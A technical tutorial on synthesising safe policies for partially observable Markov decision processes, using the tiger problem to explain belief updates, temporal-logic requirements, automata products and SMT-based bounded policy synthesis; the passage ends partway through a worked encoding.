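# Synthesising safe policies for reinforcement learning and POMDPs with SMT solvers and temporal logic

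## Partially observable decision problems and constraint solvers

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of its world, such as a robot with noisy sensors. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's next action, and most research on POMDPs looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. Policy synthesis instead starts with a requirement, such as that a robot reaches its goal without entering a forbidden area. An algorithm then either constructs a policy that provably meets the requirement or shows that no such policy exists within given bounds. One way to do this is to translate the model and the requirement into logical constraints and pass them to a solver, a program that decides whether all the constraints can hold together.

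### States, observations and beliefs

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees its state at every step in an MDP, but not in a partially observable MDP (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that has a map of an office building but sometimes overshoots when it moves and sometimes perceives a corridor as a corner. To model imperfect sensing, a POMDP adds a set of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

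The usual aim is to maximise expected discounted reward. A reward received $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The expected discounted reward equals the expected undiscounted total if the process ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$.

A planning algorithm has a model, including the numbers in $T$, $O$ and $R$, before it starts. According to Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, either a domain expert writes the model down or someone learns it from data beforehand. A reinforcement learning agent starts without a model and improves its policy by interacting with the world, sometimes learning a model along the way. Some planners fall between the two because they need only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a sampled next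 state, observation and reward. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reviews four well-known approximate planning methods for POMDPs, all of which assume a model or at least a simulator. A proof that a policy is safe is about the model, so it applies to the world only as far as the model is right.

The tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use as their illustration, is small enough to work by hand. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. Each time the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the left or on the right, correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

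The agent cannot choose its action by the state, which it does not see, and the full history of actions and observations grows with every step. It can instead keep a belief $b$, the probability distribution over states that follows from the history so far. Once the agent has the belief, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state, so a policy that maps beliefs to actions can earn as much expected reward as one that remembers everything. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

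$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor $O$ weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so in the tiger problem the sum is just the old belief. Suppose the agent starts with 0.5 for each side and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

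$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85.$$

A second sound from the left gives $0.7225/(0.7225+0.0225)$, about 0.970, and a third gives about 0.995. A sound from the right exactly cancels one from the left, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two counts. For example, five sounds from the left and three from the right give the same 0.970 as two from the left alone.

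In the tiger problem, the agent never becomes certain where the tiger is, however long it listens. The belief support, which is the set of states that the belief gives a probability above zero, contains both tiger positions at the start and still contains both after a hundred sounds. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) relies on the fact that, for a requirement that must hold with probability one, a suitable policy exists either from all beliefs with the same support or from none of them. No policy in the tiger problem finds the treasure with probability one and the tiger with probability zero, because every opened door might be the wrong one. However, a policy can find the treasure at the first opening with probability 0.99, since three agreeing sounds are enough.

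### Why expected reward does not control rare disasters

Kaelbling and colleagues computed the policy that maximises expected discounted reward in the tiger problem over an infinite horizon. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door. It needs to remember only the difference between the two counts, so a finite-state controller (a policy with a fixed number of memory states) can implement this policy without computing beliefs. When the agent opens a door, its belief that the tiger is behind the other one is 0.970, so it meets the tiger in about three openings in a hundred. This risk is compatible with maximising expected reward because, on average, the treasures outweigh the occasional loss of 100.

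*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2016) gives a starker case. A robot has to mine ore that is of type 1 with probability 0.9 and of type 2 otherwise. If it goes straight to the mining mode for type 1, its expected payoff is 45, but using that mode on type 2 ore ends in catastrophic failure and a payoff of 0. If it first identifies the ore with a sensor, it is delayed by one step but always gets 25. A policy that maximises expected payoff therefore skips the sensor and has a 0.1 probability of catastrophic failure.

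The obvious fix is a larger penalty, which generally makes disasters rarer, but the designer then sets their probability only indirectly. For the tiger problem, we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose the agent opens a door once one side leads by $n$ sounds, and let $p_n$ be its belief at that point. The agent needs $n(2p_n-1)/0.7$ listening actions on average to reach this lead, and we can use this to calculate the average reward per step for any penalty. The table omits discounting to keep the arithmetic short; including it would shift the boundaries in the last column.

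| Lead before opening | Belief when opening | Openings that meet the tiger | Penalties for which this lead earns most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound | 0.85 | 15% | about 3 to 28 |
| 2 sounds | 0.970 | 3.0% | about 28 to 114 |
| 3 sounds | 0.995 | 0.55% | about 114 to 500 |
| 4 sounds | 0.999 | 0.10% | about 500 to 2,300 |

Suppose the requirement is that at most 1% of openings meet the tiger. A penalty of 150 achieves this, but to find that figure the designer has to compute the risk of the policy that each candidate penalty produces. The right penalty also depends on the other rewards and the sensor. If the treasure is worth 20 instead of 10, the penalty at which the optimal policy switches from two sounds to three rises from about 114 to about 216, and a penalty of 150 now gives a 3% risk. Kaelbling and colleagues found that when listening is right only 65% of the time, the optimal policy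 waits for a lead of five. By the same Bayes arithmetic, that lead gives a belief of about 0.957, so more than 4% of openings meet the tiger, although the penalty is still 100.

In the tiger problem, a suitable penalty at least exists. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a planner that bounds the probability of failure, gives a small example where none does. The agent chooses once among three actions. With a penalty below 125, the best choice is an action that exceeds the permitted risk, and with a penalty above 125, it is the most cautious action. The third action respects the bound and earns more than the cautious one, but no penalty makes it the best choice, not even 125, where the other two tie. This happens because the penalty subtracts a fixed multiple of the risk from the reward. If one plots reward against risk, an action that lies below the straight line between two others scores lower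 than at least one of them, whatever the penalty.

Undurti and How (2010), in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, had already reported that large penalties do not lead to good solutions even in a relatively simple planning problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same criticism of penalties in neural network training, where a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off but does not set the level at which the constraint is met. They accept that a correct coefficient exists when the problem is convex and that penalties are reasonable for soft preferences, but they object to using penalties for requirements that are not negotiable.

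Some requirements cannot be expressed as a reward on states. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) gives the example of a robot that can pick up a cup with its left or right hand. Either hand causes a collision with probability 0.1, but the left succeeds with probability 0.9 and the right with 0.85, so using the left hand earns more whatever the reward for success and the penalty for collision. However, the requirement is that the probabilities of success and collision stay within their limits after every possible observation. If the robot uses its left hand and then sees no cup in it, the resulting belief breaks those limits, so only the right hand meets the requirement. This requirement is stricter than a cap of 0.2 on the overall probability of collision, which both hands meet. Whether a designer needs the stricter requirement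 depends on the task.

The alternative to a penalty is to make the limit part of the problem. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) defines a chance-constrained POMDP with a set of failures and a bound $\Delta$, where the task is to maximise reward while keeping the probability of failure below $\Delta$. The designer sets the acceptable failure probability directly, and any policy that violates the limit is ruled out.

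### Planning before execution and during it

Algorithms that compute policies or actions for POMDPs are called planners, or often solvers, though they are different from the SAT and SMT solvers described below. Before the agent takes its first step, an offline planner computes a policy for all the beliefs that may come up, so during execution the agent only looks up actions. The policy stays fixed once deployed, but engineers can test and validate it beforehand, an advantage that *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (2025) cites for spacecraft. Offline planning takes a lot of computation. Lauri and colleagues report that exact offline algorithms can handle only a few dozen states, and Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014) note in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* that even approximate ones often take more than an hour on large problems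 and have to start again after a small change in the environment. An online planner computes only the next action for the current belief, then waits for the observation and plans again. It can handle much larger models because it searches a limited number of steps ahead from a single belief. However, it has to finish within the time between two actions, and it never produces a complete policy that someone could check. POMCP, which samples simulated futures, is an online planner. The standard online planners mainly maximise expected reward, as *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) observes, so the problem with rare disasters applies fully to them.

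### SAT, SMT and MAX-SMT

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes a logical formula true. Let $L$ stand for "the agent opens the left door now" and $R$ for "the agent opens the right door now", and take the formula

$$(L \lor R) \land (\lnot L \lor \lnot R) \land \lnot L,$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Its three parts are clauses, and all of them have to hold: the agent opens at least one door, it does not open both, and it does not open the left one. A SAT solver returns an assignment that satisfies them, here $L$ false and $R$ true. Add a fourth clause, $\lnot R$, and the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. Anyone can check the four combinations of two variables by hand. With thousands of variables that is hopeless, and the value of a solver lies in discarding huge numbers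 of combinations without trying them one by one.

Beliefs are real numbers, so truth values alone do not get far with a POMDP. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT to formulas that also contain statements from some mathematical theory, for example arithmetic over the reals. Let $x$ be the agent's belief that the tiger is behind the right door, after either one or two sounds from the right:

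$$(x = 0.85 \lor x = 0.97) \land (\lnot L \lor x \geq 0.95) \land L$$

The middle clause is a safety rule, since it allows the agent to open the left door only at a belief of at least 0.95. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett and Tinelli, 2018) describes a common design, called the lazy approach, in which a SAT solver works with a specialised solver for the theory, here arithmetic. The SAT solver treats each comparison as a true-or-false variable and might first propose that $x = 0.85$, $x \geq 0.95$ and $L$ are all true. The arithmetic solver rejects this because 0.85 is less than 0.95, and the SAT solver records the conflict and moves on to $x = 0.97$. The answer, $L$ true and $x = 0.97$, corresponds to a plan in which the agent listens twice and opens the left door if both sounds come from the right.

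If the rule requires 0.99 instead, the formula is unsatisfiable. This result is stronger than a failed search because it rules out every assignment. However, it covers only the options in the formula. Three sounds from the right would give 0.995 and satisfy the rule, but the formula does not include that possibility.

MAX-SMT is useful when some constraints are preferences rather than requirements. It distinguishes hard clauses, which must hold, from soft clauses, of which as many as possible should hold. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) uses it to describe how a planner behaves, with the tiger problem as one of its tests and Z3 as the solver, which Wang and colleagues also use. In a simplified example, an agent has opened doors at beliefs of 0.97, 0.995 and 0.85, and the task is to find a threshold $t$ such that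 the rule "the agent opens a door when its belief is at least $t$" fits what it did. Each opening contributes a soft clause, giving $t \leq 0.97$, $t \leq 0.995$ and $t \leq 0.85$. An expert who considers anything under 0.9 reckless adds the hard clause $t \geq 0.9$. No value of $t$ satisfies all four clauses, so an SMT solver that treated them all as hard would return only "unsatisfiable". A MAX-SMT solver can return $t = 0.95$, which satisfies the hard clause and two of the soft ones and identifies the opening at 0.85 as the exception. It reports "unsatisfiable" only when the hard clauses contradict one another.

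## Stating a safety requirement in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on whole runs of a system, such as "no collision ever" or "no collision until the robot reaches its dock". Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), including operating systems, which run indefinitely and so have no final result to check. He reduced correctness to two main concepts. Invariance means that a property holds throughout a run. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later, as when an operating system grants every request. Both concepts apply to robots, which should avoid harm and complete their tasks.

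### Formulas and runs

LTL formulas describe states through labels. A labelling function $L$ gives each state the set of atomic propositions that hold there, where an atomic proposition is a basic statement such as "the robot is in a trap". A run $s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$ then yields a sequence of label sets, and each formula is either true or false of that sequence. The grammar is

$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid a \mid \lnot\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \land \varphi_2 \mid \mathsf{X}\,\varphi \mid \varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$$

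A run satisfies the proposition $a$ if $a$ holds in its first state. It satisfies $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ ("next") if the run from $s_1$ onwards satisfies $\varphi$. It satisfies $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ ("until") if, for some step $t$, the run from $s_t$ onwards satisfies $\varphi_2$ and the run from every earlier step satisfies $\varphi_1$. The formula $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") abbreviates $\text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always") abbreviates $\lnot\mathsf{F}\,\lnot\varphi$.

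| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoid | $\mathsf{G}\,\lnot trap$ | The robot never enters a trap |
| Reach-avoid | $\lnot trap\ \mathsf{U}\ goal$ | The robot reaches the goal and enters no trap before that |
| Visit infinitely often | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,goal$ | However long the robot has run, it will visit the goal again |
| Reach and stay | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,dock$ | From some step on, the robot never leaves the dock |
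| Respond to a request | $\mathsf{G}(request \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,reply)$ | Every request gets a reply |

The order of the operators matters. A robot that shuttles between two rooms forever satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}$ for both rooms and $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}$ for neither. The reach-avoid formula allows the robot to enter a trap after it has reached the goal, which $\mathsf{G}\,\lnot trap \land \mathsf{F}\,goal$ rules out. $\mathsf{F}$ sets no deadline. Pnueli set aside the question of whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, and a policy can take a million steps over each reply and still satisfy the response formula.

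The same operators can express longer tasks. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) uses $\mathsf{F}(A \land \mathsf{F}(B \land \mathsf{F}\,C))$ for visiting three areas in order and $\mathsf{F}\,A \land \mathsf{F}\,B \land \mathsf{F}\,C$ for visiting them in any order.

### What a finite run can refute or confirm

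A safety requirement is one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it (Tripakis, 2019, *Safety and Liveness*). For example, $\mathsf{G}\,\lnot trap$ is a safety requirement because a run violates it on first entering a trap, whatever happens afterwards. A requirement is a liveness requirement if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. The formulas for visiting infinitely often, for reaching and staying, and for responding are all liveness requirements, so no finite test can show that a robot violates them.

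Reach-avoid combines safety and liveness, because a run can fail either by entering a trap or by never reaching the goal. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to split any requirement given as a Büchi automaton into a safety part and a liveness part. Büchi automata are finite automata for infinite runs, and they can express every LTL formula.

A policy can often satisfy the safety part alone by doing nothing. In Rock Sample, a standard test problem, a rover collects rocks without knowing at first which are good. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found that the rover can satisfy "never pick up a bad rock" with probability 1 by never picking up a rock. When they also required it to pick up a good rock and reach the exit, the best probability of satisfying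 the whole requirement on a 4×4 map was about 0.744, mainly because all the rocks might be bad.

Requiring a robot to "always" avoid a state can also be too strong. In a grid world that Bouton and colleagues tested, 30% of the robot's moves go astray, so over an unlimited run the probability of always avoiding the forbidden cell is zero under any policy.

Conversely, a finite run can confirm some requirements. A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix that guarantees the formula holds, however the run continues. The formulas $\mathsf{F}\,goal$ and $\lnot trap\ \mathsf{U}\ goal$ are co-safe, but $\mathsf{G}\,\lnot trap$ is not, because the run may always enter a trap later. However, its negation $\mathsf{F}\,trap$ is co-safe, so a designer can still use a co-safe formula by limiting the probability of ever entering a trap.

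LTL on finite traces (LTL<sub>f</sub>) applies the operators of LTL to runs that end, which suits tasks with a definite finish. An ordinary finite automaton can check these formulas, and *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a general method for partial observability that starts by building one. However, some formulas change meaning. At the last step of a run, "eventually" can only refer to that step, so $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,goal$ and $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,goal$ both mean only that the run ends at the goal. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) therefore uses full LTL for tasks such as endless patrols.

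### Four readings of "safe"

A formula is true or false of a single run, but a policy in a POMDP can produce many different runs. A requirement on a policy therefore has to say how it treats them all together. Four versions are common, and people call a policy "safe" in each of these senses:

- **Almost-sure satisfaction:** the policy $\pi$ satisfies the formula with probability one, $\Pr^\pi(\varphi) = 1$.
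- **Threshold satisfaction:** $\Pr^\pi(\varphi) \geq \lambda$ for a chosen $\lambda$, such as 0.99.
- **A bound on expected cost:** each bad event has a cost, and the expected total must not exceed a budget.
- **A bound on the current belief:** at every step, whatever the agent has observed, its belief must stay within stated limits.

The tiger problem shows how almost-sure and threshold requirements differ. The requirement "reach the treasure and never meet the tiger on the way" is written $\lnot tiger\ \mathsf{U}\ treasure$, and the first door the agent opens determines whether it is met. Listening never rules out either door, so no policy satisfies the requirement almost surely. However, an agent can meet a 99% threshold by listening until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other, then opening the other door. This takes about 4.2 listening actions on average.

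The table below compares four policies. One of them chooses at random, before it starts, whether to open a door at a lead of two sounds (probability 0.18) or three (probability 0.82). In the expected cost, meeting the tiger counts as 1. The belief rule allows the agent to open a door only when it is at least 99% sure that the tiger is behind the other one.

| Policy | Probability of treasure first | Almost-sure | Threshold 0.99 | Expected cost at most 0.01 | Belief rule |
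|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen for ever | 0 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Open at a lead of two | 0.970 | no | no | no | no |
| Draw lots between two and three | 0.990 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Open at a lead of three | 0.995 | no | yes | yes | yes |

The agent that listens for ever satisfies the cost bound and the belief rule because neither requires it to find the treasure. The agent that draws lots keeps its overall risk just under 1% by offsetting a 3% risk on some occasions with a 0.5% risk on others. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the designer wants to limit the average risk or the risk each time a door is opened.

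An optimal policy can need to randomise. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, maximise the probability of satisfying one co-safe formula while keeping the probability of satisfying another above a threshold. In their five-state example with a threshold of 0.9, the best policy randomises and satisfies the first formula with probability 0.6, while a deterministic policy can achieve at most 0.5.

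Another weakness of a bound on expected cost is that it adds up harms of different sizes. If meeting the tiger costs 100 and scratching a door costs 1, a bound of 1 permits either scratching a door once for certain or a 1% chance of meeting the tiger.

Almost-sure satisfaction is stricter than any probability threshold below one. With a lead of $n$ sounds, the agent's probability of failure is $1/(1+(17/3)^n)$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows but never reaches it. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, say that an objective has value 1 if policies can get arbitrarily close to probability one, even if none of them attains it. They describe a version of the tiger problem with rare extra sounds, each of which can be heard only when the tiger is on a particular side. The agent can listen until it hears one of these sounds and then open the door on the other side. The probability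 that it waits for ever is zero, so this policy succeeds almost surely.

Almost-sure satisfaction has the advantage of tolerating errors in the model's probabilities. As Chatterjee and colleagues point out, whether a finite-memory policy satisfies a formula almost surely depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. With a probability threshold, the same errors can make a policy fail the requirement. If the agent hears correctly 80% of the time instead of 85%, a lead of three sounds gives a success probability of only 0.985, below the required 0.99.

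The length of the run also matters, because the original tiger problem restarts after each opened door. An agent that always waits for a lead of three satisfies the belief rule in every round, but the probability that it has met the tiger at least once after 200 openings is 0.67. If the requirement is to find the treasure infinitely often and never meet the tiger, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,treasure \land \mathsf{G}\,\lnot tiger$, then every policy with finite memory, including this agent's, succeeds with probability zero. Such a policy can start a round in only finitely many memory states, so the risk per round cannot shrink towards zero.

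A policy with unlimited memory does far better. If the agent waits for a lead of three in the first round, four in the second, and so on, the risk in each round shrinks so fast that the agent avoids the tiger forever with probability 0.993. Belly and colleagues use a similar construction in an example where an infinite-memory policy succeeds almost surely and no finite-memory policy does.

### From a formula to an automaton and a product

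To choose an action, a policy may need to know what has already happened, for example whether the robot has visited the first of two areas. An automaton keeps track of this. For co-safe formulas, a deterministic finite automaton is enough. It has a finite set of states, one of them initial and some of them accepting, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each label set. The automaton for $\lnot tiger\ \mathsf{U}\ treasure$ has three states:

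- $q_0$, undecided: the automaton starts here and stays while neither label appears. The label *treasure* takes it to $q_1$, and *tiger* takes it to $q_2$.
- $q_1$, satisfied: this is the accepting state, and the automaton never leaves it.
- $q_2$, violated: the automaton never leaves this state either.

The next step is to multiply the automaton with the POMDP. Each state of the product is a pair of a POMDP state and an automaton state. When an action $a$ moves the POMDP from $s$ to $s'$, the automaton reads the labels of $s'$ and moves from its current state $q$ to $\delta(q, L(s'))$. The product makes both moves in one step, with the POMDP's probability $T(s,a,s')$. The actions and observations stay the same. Because labels belong to states, the tiger problem needs four states here: tiger left, tiger right, tiger met and treasure found. After either of the last two, the problem restarts.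 Pairing these four states with the automaton's three gives 12 pairs. Two of them cannot occur, because the automaton is no longer undecided once the agent has met the tiger or found the treasure.

That leaves ten pairs, but the rest of the run makes no difference once the automaton is in $q_1$ or $q_2$. An algorithm can therefore merge the four pairs containing $q_1$ into a single success state and the four containing $q_2$ into a single failure state. The result has four states: tiger left, tiger right, success and failure. The 99% requirement is now to reach the success state with probability at least 0.99. This model is no larger than the original, which is consistent with Bouton and colleagues' remark that a formula with a single "until" does not need the product.

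Formulas that require more memory lead to larger products. In the Hallway problem, where a robot finds its way around an office, Chatterjee and colleagues needed 120 states when the robot had to reach one area. They needed 453 when it had to visit three areas in any order, because the automaton has to record which areas the robot has visited.

A stricter requirement can have a smaller automaton. Zhou and colleagues used a 50×50 grid with goals and traps. Reaching a goal and never entering a trap requires a three-state automaton, which gives 7,500 product states. Visiting the goal infinitely often without entering a trap is a stricter requirement, but it needs only two automaton states and 5,000 product states, because the automaton does not have to record whether the robot has been to the goal before. According to Bouton and colleagues, the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the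 number of atomic propositions in the worst case, though heuristics usually keep it reasonable.

For requirements on infinite runs, the automaton needs a different acceptance condition. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that passes through accepting states infinitely often, and a Rabin automaton can also specify states that the run may visit only finitely often. An algorithm then looks for parts of the product where the agent can stay forever while meeting this condition. Bouton and colleagues find these parts as if the agent could see the state, and reward the planner for reaching them. Zhou and colleagues show that this can overrate states that look the same to the agent but require different actions.

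The agent may also be unsure of the automaton's state. If it sees what is behind the door it opens, it knows whether it has succeeded. If it opens a door after a lead of three and can't see what is behind it, it believes with probability 0.995 that it has succeeded and 0.005 that it has failed. Bouton and colleagues allow for this by keeping a belief over pairs of POMDP and automaton states. In *Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks* (2023), the agent receives the labels as feedback, so it can work out the automaton's state if it knows the automaton.

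### Requirements on beliefs instead of hidden states

Some requirements are about what the agent knows. Xuan and Wang (2025), in *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives*, give the example of a drone that has to locate a moving target before it lands. Labels on hidden states cannot easily express this, because the drone may hover directly above the target and still be unsure where it is. Their logic, co-safe linear inequality temporal logic (sc-iLTL), keeps the operators $\mathsf{X}$, $\mathsf{U}$ and $\mathsf{F}$ but uses inequalities of the form

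$$p^\top b > c$$

as atomic propositions. Here $b$ is the belief written as a vector, $p$ is a vector of weights and $c$ is a number. If $p$ has a 1 for every unsafe state and a 0 for all others, then $p^\top b$ is the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state.

Xuan and Wang tested the drone on a 4×4 grid, which has 256 hidden states because the drone and the target can each be in 16 places. The drone had to locate the target with more than 90% confidence before reaching the landing zone. The algorithm forms the product of a four-state automaton with the drone's beliefs rather than with the hidden states. Since the drone computes its own belief, it can always determine the current automaton state. The usual point-based planners no longer apply to this product, so Xuan and Wang used a tree search that samples possible futures. The drone succeeded in 87 of 100 simulated runs, taking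 about 41 steps on average. Four runs failed by exceeding the 100-step limit, and Xuan and Wang attribute the other nine failures to randomness in the search.

The safe-reachability requirement of Wang and colleagues has a similar form. With tolerances $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, we can write it as

$$\big(b(unsafe) < \delta_2\big)\ \mathsf{U}\ \big(b(goal) > 1-\delta_1\big)$$

where $b(unsafe)$ and $b(goal)$ are the total probabilities of the unsafe states and the goal states. Xuan and Wang maximise the probability that a belief formula holds, whereas Wang and colleagues require theirs to hold after every possible sequence of observations.

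In the tiger problem, this means that whether a policy meets the requirement can depend on whether the agent sees what was behind the door it opened. Suppose both tolerances are 0.01 and the agent opens a door at a lead of three. If it never learns what was behind the door, it meets the requirement. If it sees what was there, one possible observation is the tiger, which raises its belief in the unsafe state to 1. So no policy that opens a door can meet the requirement in this case, even though the risk is the same. In such problems, it makes more sense to limit the belief before the action, as the belief rule in the table does.

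### What a formula leaves out

A formula may fail to express what its author meant. Suppose a designer wants the agent in the tiger problem to be sure before it opens a door and writes

$$\lnot opened\ \mathsf{U}\ \big(b(left) > 0.99 \lor b(right) > 0.99\big)$$

where $b(left)$ and $b(right)$ are the probabilities of the two tiger positions. An agent that is 99.5% sure that the tiger is on the left and then opens the left door satisfies this formula.

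A formula of the form "if this happens, then that must follow" also holds when the condition never arises. One requirement that Zhou and colleagues tested was that a robot must avoid traps and, whenever it reaches goal 2, must later reach goal 1. A robot that never reaches goal 2 satisfies the second part without going to goal 1. On the 50×50 grid, their planner satisfied the full requirement with probability 1, but it reached goal 1 while avoiding traps with a probability of only 0.334.

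The labels can be wrong as well. If the map marks a stairwell as ordinary floor, a policy that provably satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\lnot trap$ in the model may still send the robot down the stairs. Requirements on beliefs have a similar problem, because the agent computes its belief from the model. Suppose the model assumes that the agent hears correctly 85% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. After a lead of three sounds, the agent believes that it is 99.5% safe when it is really 98.5% safe, so it wrongly concludes that it has met a 99% limit.

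A proof also covers only the harms included in the formula. In the kitchen example of Wang and colleagues, the robot has to pick up a cup without colliding with anything. This requirement does not forbid spilling the cup's contents, and if spilling makes the task easier, a solver may well return a policy that does so. The formula $\mathsf{G}\,\lnot(collision \lor spill)$ forbids both harms and needs no larger an automaton than $\mathsf{G}\,\lnot collision$. However, the model also has to distinguish full cups from spilled ones, which can double its number of states.

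## Searching for a policy over a bounded number of steps with an SMT solver

Bounded policy synthesis, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an SMT solver to search for a policy that reaches a goal safely within a limited number of steps, called the horizon. Without this limit, no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable policy exists. The method's encoding comes from bounded model checking, a technique for finding errors in hardware and software.

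### Unrolling a system step by step

A model checker tests whether every run of a system satisfies a temporal-logic formula. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues turn this test into a series of SAT problems. They choose a length $k$ and write a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when a run of that length violates the temporal-logic formula. If the solver finds no solution, they increase $k$ and try again, so the first violation they find is one of the shortest.

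Their example is a register of three bits. Every step shifts the bits by one place and should feed in a 0, so that the register is empty after three steps, but a faulty version feeds in a 1. Let $x_i$ be the content after $i$ steps, $I$ the condition on the initial content and $T$ the relation between one content and the next. Two steps of the register then give

$$I(x_0) \land T(x_0,x_1) \land T(x_1,x_2).$$

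This is called unrolling, because the solver receives a separate copy of the variables for each step. Only an infinite run can violate the requirement that the register is eventually empty. The formula must therefore also state that each of the three copies contains a 1 and that the last copy leads back to one of the three, so that the run can repeat for ever. Setting every bit to 1 satisfies the formula and reveals the fault.

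A reach-avoid requirement needs no such loop, since a finite run can confirm it. For "$p$ until $q$" within $k$ steps, Biere and colleagues write

$$\bigvee_{j=0}^{k}\Big(q(s_j) \land \bigwedge_{n=0}^{j-1} p(s_n)\Big),$$

which applies the definition of "until" to steps 0 to $k$. A model checker uses a formula like this to find a run that breaks a requirement. A planner can use the same formula to find a run that meets one.

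### The constraints for a POMDP

Since the agent does not see the state, Wang and colleagues unroll its beliefs instead. For a given action and observation, Bayes' rule yields exactly one new belief, which we can write as $b_i = \tau(b_{i-1},a_i,o_i)$. With the tolerances from the previous section, a belief is safe if $b(unsafe) < \delta_2$, and a safe belief is a goal belief if $b(goal) > 1-\delta_1$. The full constraint for horizon $k$ is

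$$\Phi_k = (b_0 = b_{init}) \land \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \big(b_i = \tau(b_{i-1},a_i,o_i)\big) \land \bigvee_{i=0}^{k}\Big(b_i \in Goal \land \bigwedge_{j=0}^{i-1} b_j \in Safe\Big).$$

The three parts fix the initial belief, link each belief to the next, and require a goal belief at some step with only safe beliefs before it. The last part has the same form as the "until" formula above.

The solver assigns values to the actions, observations and beliefs. A solution, called a plan, covers a single sequence of observations. Because the solver also assigns the observations, a plan shows only that the agent succeeds if it observes exactly that sequence.

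The tiger problem is small enough to solve by hand. We can use its four-state version, in which a belief consists of the probabilities $l$ (tiger left), $r$ (tiger right), $w$ (treasure found) and $f$ (tiger met). The run ends when the agent opens a door, and the agent does not see what was behind it. With both tolerances at 0.2 and a horizon of 2, the constraints are:

- **Start:** $l_0 = r_0 = 0.5$ and $w_0 = f_0 = 0$.
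- **Listen and hear the tiger on the left:** $l_i = \dfrac{0.85\,l_{i-1}}{0.85\,l_{i-1}+0.15\,r_{i-1}}$ and $r_i = 1-l_i$, while $w_i = f_i = 0$. For a sound from the right, $l$ and $r$ swap roles.
- **Open the right door:** $w_i = l_{i-1}$, $f_i = r_{i-1}$ and $l_i = r_i = 0$. For the left door, $w$ and $f$ swap roles.
- **Goal:** $w_0 > 0.8$, or $w_1 > 0.8$ with $f_0 < 0.2$, or $w_2 > 0.8$ with $f_0 < 0.2$ and $f_1 < 0.2$.

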